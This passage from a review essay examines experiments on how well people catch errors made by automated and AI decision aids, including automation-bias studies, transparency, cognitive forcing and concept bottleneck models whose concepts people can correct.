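Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what had happened to those 11 students. This time, 88 new engineering students all used the most automated aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had been.

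Only 11 of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't checked everything they needed. Four had opened all the necessary readings but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The last student reported the contradictory readings accurately but followed the aid anyway and couldn't clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

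These numbers are small, but each of the three failures needs a different remedy. Easier access to the evidence might help people who don't look at it, but would do little for people who look without taking in what they see. A clearer display may not help people who see the contradiction and still trust the aid, because their problem is how they weigh the evidence.

Opening a measurement doesn't guarantee that someone will check it properly. The four students remembered the reading that the diagnosis implied, or failed to connect two readings that contradicted it. A cardiologist who sees "reduced" before the outline might likewise take the outline as confirmation. If the outline comes first, there is no conclusion to confirm, but the experiment can't show whether changing the order would have helped, because all of these students already had the diagnosis when they looked at the readings.

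Seeing the aid fail had a clearer effect. The aid gave half of the students one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 accepted its diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail. In the groups that worked for four half-hour blocks, students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, and the others checked 92.0%. The early failure also lowered their trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered, but they kept checking just as carefully.

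This is more encouraging than *Looks Fine to Me*, where people's catch rate seemed to fall sharply after one correct task. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that the engineering students had trained on a fixed set of readings for each fault, so they knew exactly what a careful check involved.

### Students and professionals

Most of this evidence comes from students who learned an artificial task in a few hours. In a 2018 commentary, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it predicts what happens in a power station or a cockpit. They note that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and another gave them a futuristic task that only partly matched their expertise. That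 leaves two experiments, one with air traffic controllers and Sarter and Schroeder's with pilots.

These four experiments show no common pattern. For routine performance, their taus were −0.816, 0, 0 and 1. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and its tau was zero. Four experiments can't show that the lumberjack effect is absent among professionals, but they do show how little evidence there is that it is present.

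Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is to ranking systems by degree of automation at all. They argue that complex systems contain so many interacting automatic functions that a single scale doesn't describe them. They cite an American aviation report on several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation. After some experience, the airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that fit no simple hierarchy. AI systems that display an outline, a number and a label together are hard to rank for the same reason. It may be more useful to ask what the overseer can check and which outputs affect the final result than to ask which output is "more automated".

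The commentary also drew on early results from the two researchers' own experiment, which they later reported in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). The experiment tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with varying degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Under the lumberjack effect, situation awareness should fall as automation increases, but it rose, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures didn't appear.

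Four defenders of the effect, including Wickens and Onnasch, objected the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They argue that the simulator test involved a failure in the plant rather than in the aid, because a valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working. A working aid may well help a crew find a stuck valve, so good performance in that situation doesn't show how the crew would manage if the aid stopped or gave wrong instructions.

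Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The students who looked without seeing likewise knew which readings to open but not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt further removed from the process as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with the failures, and that with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real effect.

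In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few experiments with real operators, and they call the question open.

The nuclear crews' results don't show whether status information is safer than advice when an aid is wrong, because their aid never gave them false information. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment did test this with 27 professional pilots, and it favoured status information, but it is a single small experiment.

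### Showing how an aid reached its advice

More recent experiments mostly keep the recommendation and add information about how the aid reached it. Researchers call this transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that greater transparency considerably improved the accuracy of people working with automation and also made them depend on it more. The findings are compatible because an aid that is usually right will improve the results of anyone who follows it more often.

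In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship online to avoid collisions, while an aid advised them to turn left or right. The researchers told them beforehand that the aid considered the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the rules of navigation. The students followed the advice more often, and steered more safely, than participants in an earlier experiment with a similar aid. Those participants had followed the advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time.

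In the new experiment, the aid's advice was wrong in 4 of the 32 scenarios that called for a turn. A student who always obeyed would have turned the right way in the other 28 and caught none of the errors. Better steering therefore doesn't show that students caught more of the aid's errors. The comparison is also weak because it is between two separate experiments, and only the new aid's advice accounted for the navigation rules. Either the explanation or the changed advice could have made people more willing to follow the aid.

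In a second experiment, half of the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) had found a benefit in the cockpit. Thirty instructor pilots used a neural-network aid to detect and handle icing over 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

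This last result suggests why confidence estimates helped the pilots but not the students navigating the ship. A pilot who responded to the wrong kind of icing could feel that the aircraft wasn't recovering and try something else, whereas the students couldn't change course again once they had chosen a turn. A confidence estimate can help by prompting people to look for other evidence, if there is any and they still have time to act on it. Other differences, such as the pilots' expertise, could also explain the contrast.

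*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) comes closest of all these experiments to testing whether checkable measurements help. Its 193 participants, mostly students, chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, with different weights for each mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as a thunderstorm, could change any of the three values. An aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B.

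All participants saw the aid's final score for each vehicle on each of the three qualities. Half also saw how the aid had calculated it: the original value, the hazards it had taken into account, and the amount it had added or subtracted for each. The aid's errors were in these steps. It might leave out a storm, or add 10 minutes for one when the map showed that it should add 14. These participants could therefore find the error by comparing the displayed calculation with the map, much as a cardiologist can compare an outline with the video.

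Seeing the aid's calculation made people faster and more accurate, and they found the work less demanding. Participants whose aid was right only 65% of the time tended to reject good advice, and seeing the calculation removed this tendency. But participants whose aid was right 90% of the time tended to accept bad advice, and seeing the calculation didn't change that. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people monitor a reliable aid less closely, in which case they may never compare its figures with the evidence.

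This failure is harder to dismiss because the task encouraged checking. For every mission, participants had to choose a plan and state whether the aid's information was accurate, and they then learned whether they had been right. People overseeing an aid at work would seldom be asked that question or get that feedback. However, the recommendation was always on the screen, so the experiment does not show whether people would have caught more errors if they had seen the scores and the calculation but had to choose the vehicle without being shown a Plan A.

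## Do people catch more errors when AI supports the steps of a decision?

The participants in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment always saw Plan A first, so they had to check whether anything was wrong with it. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) calls this reasoning backward, where a person starts from an answer and works back to the facts behind it. In forward reasoning, the person starts from the facts and works towards an answer. A cardiologist reasons backward when checking the word "reduced" against the video, and forward when tracing the chamber, calculating the ejection fraction and then choosing a label.

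Process-oriented support is meant to aid forward reasoning. Its designers find out which part of a task people struggle with, use AI for that part and leave the answer to the person. Pathologists, for example, have trouble finding small tumours in huge images. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that directs them to suspicious regions without revealing how it classified those regions. The tool errs towards flagging too much, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the flagged regions can be fairly sure that there is none elsewhere. That assurance depends on the tool's sensitivity, because the pathologist may never look at the rest of the image.

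Zhang and Reicherts want an alternative to AI recommendations for two reasons. In earlier experiments, people's overreliance on an AI's recommendations grew with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread out. People also relied on the AI roughly as much as they should in easy decisions but far too much in difficult ones, where they had little basis for disagreeing.

### Hints for pilots who have to divert

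When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots must quickly choose another airport. Zhang and colleagues gave 32 professional pilots this task in a flight simulator. All of them had a table of nearby airports with the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel left on arrival. What the AI added to the table differed between four groups of eight. (The "AI" was a hand-tuned formula that scored each airport.)

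In the most revealing of the three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The AI's first choice was Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and well connected to it. But other flights bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Neither the AI nor the table took traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only the information in the table.

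| Interface | What the AI added | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, with yellow and red marks on values that barely met or missed the AI's criteria | 6 of 8 |
| Local hints | Yellow and red marks on possible problems, from normal flight onwards, but no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
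| Both | Hints in normal flight, then recommendations once something went wrong | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02 by a one-sided Fisher's exact test). The same test gives p = 0.30 for recommendations versus hints and p = 0.16 for recommendations versus the combination. So the experiment is evidence that recommendations led pilots to overlook traffic, but it doesn't establish that hints are safer.

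The pilots' comments as they worked are consistent with backward reasoning. In the group with recommendations, only two pilots thought of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations when drawing up their options. But the hints also influenced pilots. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots who saw the mark found it hard to ignore, even though they judged the runway safe. Pilots with the plain table said little or nothing about the runway. Colouring the braking condition red adds a judgment to a measurement. The plain table came closest to showing only measurements, and the pilots who used it made the fewest errors.

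The scenario tested whether pilots would consider a factor that the AI's table left out. It doesn't show how often they would catch a wrong number in the table.

The time savings depended on the situation. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, pilots with hints 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner. The differences among the three AI groups were not significant. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both were again the fastest, deciding 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone. This advantage is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. In the Hamburg scenario, which had no time pressure, the interface made no clear difference to decision time.

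Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed of the combination to the pilots' earlier planning. Many had used the hints in normal flight to settle on Casablanca for any urgent landing, so the AI's recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone still had to check them. The hints moved some of the work to a quieter part of the flight. This didn't help in the Hamburg scenario, because the pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. The experiment didn't test what happens when a wrong recommendation matches a pilot's wrong plan, but pilots would probably accept it just as quickly.

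In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's main benefit was having so much information in one place. Only three asked why the AI had recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Even a simple quantity like flying time is hard to check if the overseer doesn't know what it includes.

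### Comments on an investor's own plan

People can also avoid starting from the AI's answer by writing a plan for the AI to comment on. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with AI recommendations in a simulated investment task. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed a portfolio of funds for a cautious 40-year-old. Each participant used two tools, in random order. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked for a written plan with reasons, then inserted comments about risks and gaps.

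Investors took an average of 8.6 minutes with recommendations and 17.5 minutes with comments, though they spent almost half of the 17.5 minutes writing the plan. The comments led them to add slightly more countries to their portfolios (3.0 against 2.3), while the recommendations did slightly more to balance the portfolios across industries. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues deliberately ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

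Eleven participants preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments. Those who preferred the recommendations found them quicker and easier to act on. More people said they had gained new insights from the recommendations (67%) than from the comments (52%). Some participants complained that the comments contained only approval of what they had written or were too general to use. Those who preferred the comments felt more in control, and some found them easier to verify because the comments discussed reasoning they already knew.

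After using recommendations, 86% of participants felt confident in their decisions, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. With comments, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the gap between confidence and satisfaction after recommendations may reflect a form of overreliance. This evidence is indirect, since a sensible portfolio can still lose money. The task had no correct answer and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show which tool helped people catch more mistakes.

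It does show that forward reasoning can make people attached to their own plan. One investor admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another said that people with a firm plan treat contrary advice as noise. Writing the plan first may protect people from the AI's errors but make their own errors harder to correct.

### Evidence for and against each answer

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, so the person decides. A doctor who suspects melanoma could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for a harmless mole.

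One way to measure such evidence is by its weight. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

weight of evidence = log [P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false)]

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of melanomas have a ragged border but only 15% of other moles do. The ratio is 4, and the weight, its natural logarithm, is about +1.4. If 20% of melanomas and 80% of other moles have an even colour, an even colour has a weight of about −1.4. The weights cancel, so a mole with both features is as likely to be a melanoma as before, provided the two features occur independently within each group.

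*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that displays positive and negative evidence of this kind for skin cancer diagnoses. A doctor can look at the mole to see whether its border is ragged, but has to trust the model for the weight it gives that feature. If the bars for all the features point to melanoma, the tool has effectively recommended that diagnosis.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach in experiments with people. Participants who received weighted evidence for and against the hypotheses made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than those who received recommendations. They also did better than participants who received only an explanation, which suggests that both the form of the evidence and the absence of a recommendation mattered. But underreliance also increased slightly, so some of the reduced reliance came from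 rejecting good information.

Weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) therefore recommends evaluative AI mainly for experts who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale.

### Adding evidence to the answer

Many AI products show the evidence next to their answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in fact-checking. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict of true or false and how certain it was, given as a number. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. All three groups could open the two documents the AI had based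 its verdict on. For each claim, participants either used the verdict or asked for more research.

| Group | Accepted wrong verdicts | Accepted correct verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 39% | 76% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explained | 32% | 71% | 55% |
| No explanation | 36% | 73% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdicts, but they made people less likely to open all the documents, presumably because an explanation often seemed sufficient.

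We can't tell from this experiment whether access to evidence lowers overreliance, because every group had the evidence. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen, yet they accepted about 36% of the wrong verdicts. They also declined 27% of the correct ones. Declining meant asking for more research, so participants could decline a wrong verdict without finding the AI's mistake. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Those people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so much of the effect may have come from the mere presence of sources.

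A change that Warren and colleagues made during testing may be more informative. In the first three sessions, they asked people whether each claim was true, and people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI because they could answer without it. The researchers therefore asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead, and added a five-minute limit. Three sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that the question people are asked affects whether they reason forward or backward, even when the screen stays the same.

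### When seeing the model's workings makes people worse

More information can also make errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw how the model calculated it, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom.

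The last two apartments in the first experiment each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model overpriced both because it didn't account for the unusual combination of rooms. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The result was the same when the experiment was repeated with 750 new participants and lower prices. For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's prediction.

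People who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were the best at predicting its output, but they could still fail to notice when it was badly wrong. Misunderstanding the model therefore doesn't explain the missed errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing that the apartment was strange. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. With this note, the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared, which supports their explanation. In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the first two experiments. This is weaker evidence that deciding first helps, because the experiment also presented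 the strange apartments in random order instead of leaving them until last.

The type of error matters too. The fault was in the model's decision rule. The apartment did have three bathrooms and the arithmetic was correct, so someone who checked every number would have found nothing wrong. The experiments therefore don't test whether people can spot a wrong measurement, though they are a good argument against displaying all of a model's workings by default.

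### Making people decide first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, put the error in an intermediate output. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and recommended a replacement, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the most important ingredient, so it left that ingredient off the list and recommended replacing a different one. Participants could find the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

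Some participants saw all this at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to engage with the meal first, an approach Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing. They made their own choice before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for its advice, or had to click to request it. Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but is meant to get people thinking before they rely on it.

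| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The 8% is striking for anyone hoping to improve oversight by showing measurements next to a recommendation. People could see both the faulty list and the evidence in the photograph, and those working alone found the right ingredient about half the time. Nobody in the experiment saw the list without the recommendation, so it's unclear how much of the harm the recommendation caused.

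Forcing recovered a little under half of the loss, but it didn't improve accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% with forcing. So people probably rejected more good advice with forcing, which offset some of the gain from catching more errors.

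Participants didn't find the task harder with forcing, but they rated the system as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In those cases, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking.

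People sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's wrong one. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer diabetes meal-planning questions alone, then showed them the AI's answers. When the AI was wrong, people had first given 203 correct answers and 283 incorrect ones. After seeing the AI's answer, they abandoned 94 of the correct answers (46%) and corrected 19 of the incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues then added further support, which differed between groups. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion produced no significant gain in accuracy, but with only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain.

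Forcing and process-oriented support require different kinds of effort. People who must decide first do the whole task unaided. The pilots' hints helped them form their own view, and they were not significantly slower than pilots with recommendations in any scenario. But the evidence for forcing is stronger, since it comes from a larger experiment with repeated planted errors, while the evidence for hints comes from eight pilots in each group and a single missing factor. Forcing may not require a full unaided decision. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three versions of forcing, so a 30-second wait might work about as well, at least when the evidence is as easy to inspect as a plate of food.

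## Does it help to make a model predict through concepts that people can correct?

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people could see that the AI had left an ingredient off its list, but they couldn't add it and get a new recommendation. A concept bottleneck model allows this kind of correction. An encoder, g, turns the input x into a list of named features, called concepts, c = g(x). A predictor, f, then computes the answer from the concepts, y = f(c). If a person changes the list to c′, the software runs the predictor again and displays f(c′).

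*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design and tried it on knee X-rays and bird photographs. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points to newer systems with the same structure, in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action.

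### A sparrow with a striped chest

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues built a model that tells apart Savannah sparrows and Le Conte's sparrows. It looks for six features, three typical of each species, and combines them in a weighted sum. The points in this example are invented.

| Feature | Points | Model's reading | Effect on total |
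|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +6 | Absent | −6 |
| Crested head | +2 | Absent | −2 |
| White throat | +1 | Present | +1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | Present | −2 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −2 | Absent | +2 |
| Plain sides | −2 | Absent | +2 |

A feature adds its points if the model finds it and subtracts them if it doesn't. The model answers "Savannah" if the total is positive and "Le Conte's" if it is negative. Here the total is −5, so the model answers "Le Conte's", but the bird is a Savannah sparrow whose stripes the encoder missed. If a person marks the striped chest as present, the total rises to 7 and the answer changes to "Savannah". The person needs to recognize stripes but doesn't need to know either species.

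### Corrections from an answer key

Researchers usually test such corrections without people. They replace the model's concepts with the true ones from a labelled dataset and measure how much the answers improve. Koh and colleagues found a significant rise in accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a rise from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The simulated corrections fixed 41% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong.

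The model in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image in words and then classifies the description. The paper reports gains of 12 to 14 points from "human intervention", but the corrections came from the dataset. For images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, the researchers added the true class's top-ranked concept to the description. A person could reliably choose that concept only if they already knew the image's true class.

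These tests show what an overseer could gain by noticing every wrong concept and leaving the correct ones unchanged, but not how often real people would do so.

### Corrections by real people

Bogani and colleagues tested their models with 705 people recruited online, of whom 342 identified sparrows and 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The email concepts included time pressure, a request for a reply and an "operational tone". Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was wrong about two of them. The five most accurate people in each group won £5.

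| What participants saw | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In the email task, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of AI support than they did alone. In the bird task, they did significantly better only with the two displays that included concepts. But showing concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task compared with showing the label alone.

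There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong label gave the right answer, and accuracy on the items that the model got wrong is the catch rate. For emails, this was 68% with fixed concepts and 55% with the label alone (p = 0.047). But people without any AI did about as well on these emails as people who saw the fixed concepts, so the concepts may have protected people from being misled by the label without making them better at judging the emails. The group that could change the concepts didn't catch significantly more errors than the label-only group.

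For birds, the catch rate was 60% when people could change the concepts. The overall averages imply rates of roughly 55% with the label alone and 50% with fixed concepts. Unaided people got about 69% of the same photographs right. None of these differences was significant. The AI did help with birds when it was right. People scored 90% on those photographs with fixed concepts, compared with 74% unaided.

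People changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. In the invented example of six measurements, the overseer had to catch more errors than this, about 40%, to match someone checking a single recommendation. The comparison is loose, because participants in the bird and email tasks could also reject the label without changing any concepts.

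Participants judged birds more accurately when they had changed at least one concept (88% against 79%), but not emails (82% against 83%). One reason may be that the email concepts were vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the items, they initially agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

Another reason is that correct concepts would hardly have improved the email model. On 1,000 test emails, its predictor was correct about 93% of the time with the dataset's own concepts and 92.3% of the time with the encoder's. Most of the model's errors therefore came from something other than misread concepts, such as missing concepts, a poor decision rule or bad labels in the dataset. The researchers had also removed the senders' addresses because a suspicious address is strong evidence of fraud that none of the six concepts covered, but someone checking real emails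 would want that evidence.

Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, people who couldn't change the concepts tended to reject more correct labels as the number of wrong concepts rose, while people who could change them did not. The two groups' trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant on its own.

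No group saw the concepts without the label, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more errors if they had reached their own answer first.

### The people who never made a correction

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the bird task). When Bogani and colleagues excluded those 30 from the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

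But this no longer compares randomly assigned groups. People who bother to correct features are probably more careful than average. The label-only group still included its less careful members, whom the researchers couldn't identify the same way because that group had no features to correct.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection, but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole result because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Their supplementary tables weaken that argument. After the exclusion, the odds of a correct answer on birds rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of unaided people, an increase of about 36%. For emails, they rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times, or about 24%. Correcting email concepts had no measurable benefit, so selection is a likely explanation for the increase there, and it could also explain much of the increase for birds.

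It is also unclear whether the people who remained were better at catching errors. They did significantly better than the label-only group on birds the model got right (p = 0.031), but not on birds it got wrong.

A different kind of selection may have hidden some of the benefit of concepts. In the bird task, the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check. This removed 130 people from the unaided group and 38 from the label-only group, but only 9 from the group that could change concepts. The people left in the groups without concepts may therefore have been unusually attentive. The safest comparison still includes the people who made no corrections, and in that comparison the four-point advantage over the label alone could easily be due to chance.

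### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let both experts and lay people correct a model's concepts. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten images showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of these images correctly. It reported 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the experts could change each one with a slider.

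The seven of the 12 participants who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the other five. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. It also had no group without AI and no group with only the label, so we can't tell from it whether the concepts themselves helped.

In the lay study, 104 people played Blackjack with an AI that suggested moves. Those who saw its concepts played more accurately than those who saw only its suggestions (one-tailed p = 0.042). Of the 52 people who could also change the concepts, 23 did so, but they were not significantly more accurate than the rest.

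The corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answers. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes and 29 of the Blackjack players' 243 altered the answer. Answers improved mainly when players used a model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models mostly gave little weight to the concepts that people chose to change.

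Many of the changes weren't corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the experts' changes and 160 of the players' as adjustments, in which people tried intermediate values or moved the same slider repeatedly. Some people were exploring how the model worked. Counting every edit as a caught error would therefore overstate the share of errors people catch.

The experts who used the sliders agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time on the images where they made changes. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, because it is close to the model's 70% accuracy. But people can agree with a model about as often as it is right and still reject some of its correct answers and accept some of its wrong ones.

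### When a correct concept hides the reason for the answer

A correction can also fail because of leakage, where the model's version of a concept contains information beyond what its name suggests. Suppose an encoder scores "white throat" from 0 to 1, and gives 0.95 to white-throated Savannah sparrows and 0.70 to white-throated Le Conte's sparrows. The screen correctly shows "white throat: yes" for both, but the predictor can use the difference in scores to tell the species apart. An overseer who checks the throat will find nothing wrong and won't learn what determined the answer. Setting both scores to 1 would erase that difference.

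Bogani and colleagues' display also showed less than the predictor used. It showed each concept only as detected or not, while the predictor used how strongly the encoder had detected it. They warned participants that the same combination of displayed concepts could therefore lead to different labels.

Training can encourage leakage. Developers often train the encoder and predictor together to minimise

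error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is small, the encoder incurs little penalty for distorting the concepts, so it can improve the answer by passing on extra information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used λ = 0.01 for its bird model. In its dataset, all training photographs of a species also had the same concept labels. A bird photographed from behind may therefore be labelled "striped chest", and an encoder can learn to predict that label by recognising the species instead of the stripes.

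Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Write C for the true value of a concept, Ĉ for the model's version and Y for the correct answer. The concept leaks information about the answer if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Concepts can also leak information about one another. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose a score for each kind of leakage.

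Skirzyński and colleagues used artificial data to study how leakage affects corrections. They generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot, which differ in features such as the shape of their heads and feet. Because they wrote the rule that determines the type, they knew which concepts mattered. An ordinary neural network that predicted the type directly from the picture was right 88% of the time. The concept models did better or worse than that depending on where their concepts came from.

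| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before correction | After correcting all concepts on selected robots |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list people might draw up from incomplete examples | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with a model labelling the pictures | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by a model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

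With machine-made concepts or labels, supplying the true concept values made the answers worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's numerical concept values with its own yes-or-no answers. This left the model's description of the robot unchanged, so a model that relied only on those answers should have kept its accuracy. With the language model's list of concepts, accuracy fell by 7.8 points, the same as when the researchers supplied the true values. The model had been using information in the exact numbers, which any correction removed. The standard model with concepts from the true rule lost no accuracy in this test.

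The pattern also appeared in real images. On skin lesions, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled the concepts. With machine-labelled concepts, correcting every concept lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%, and correcting only up to two lowered it to 60.0%. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with machine-labelled concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, although this result comes from a single training run.

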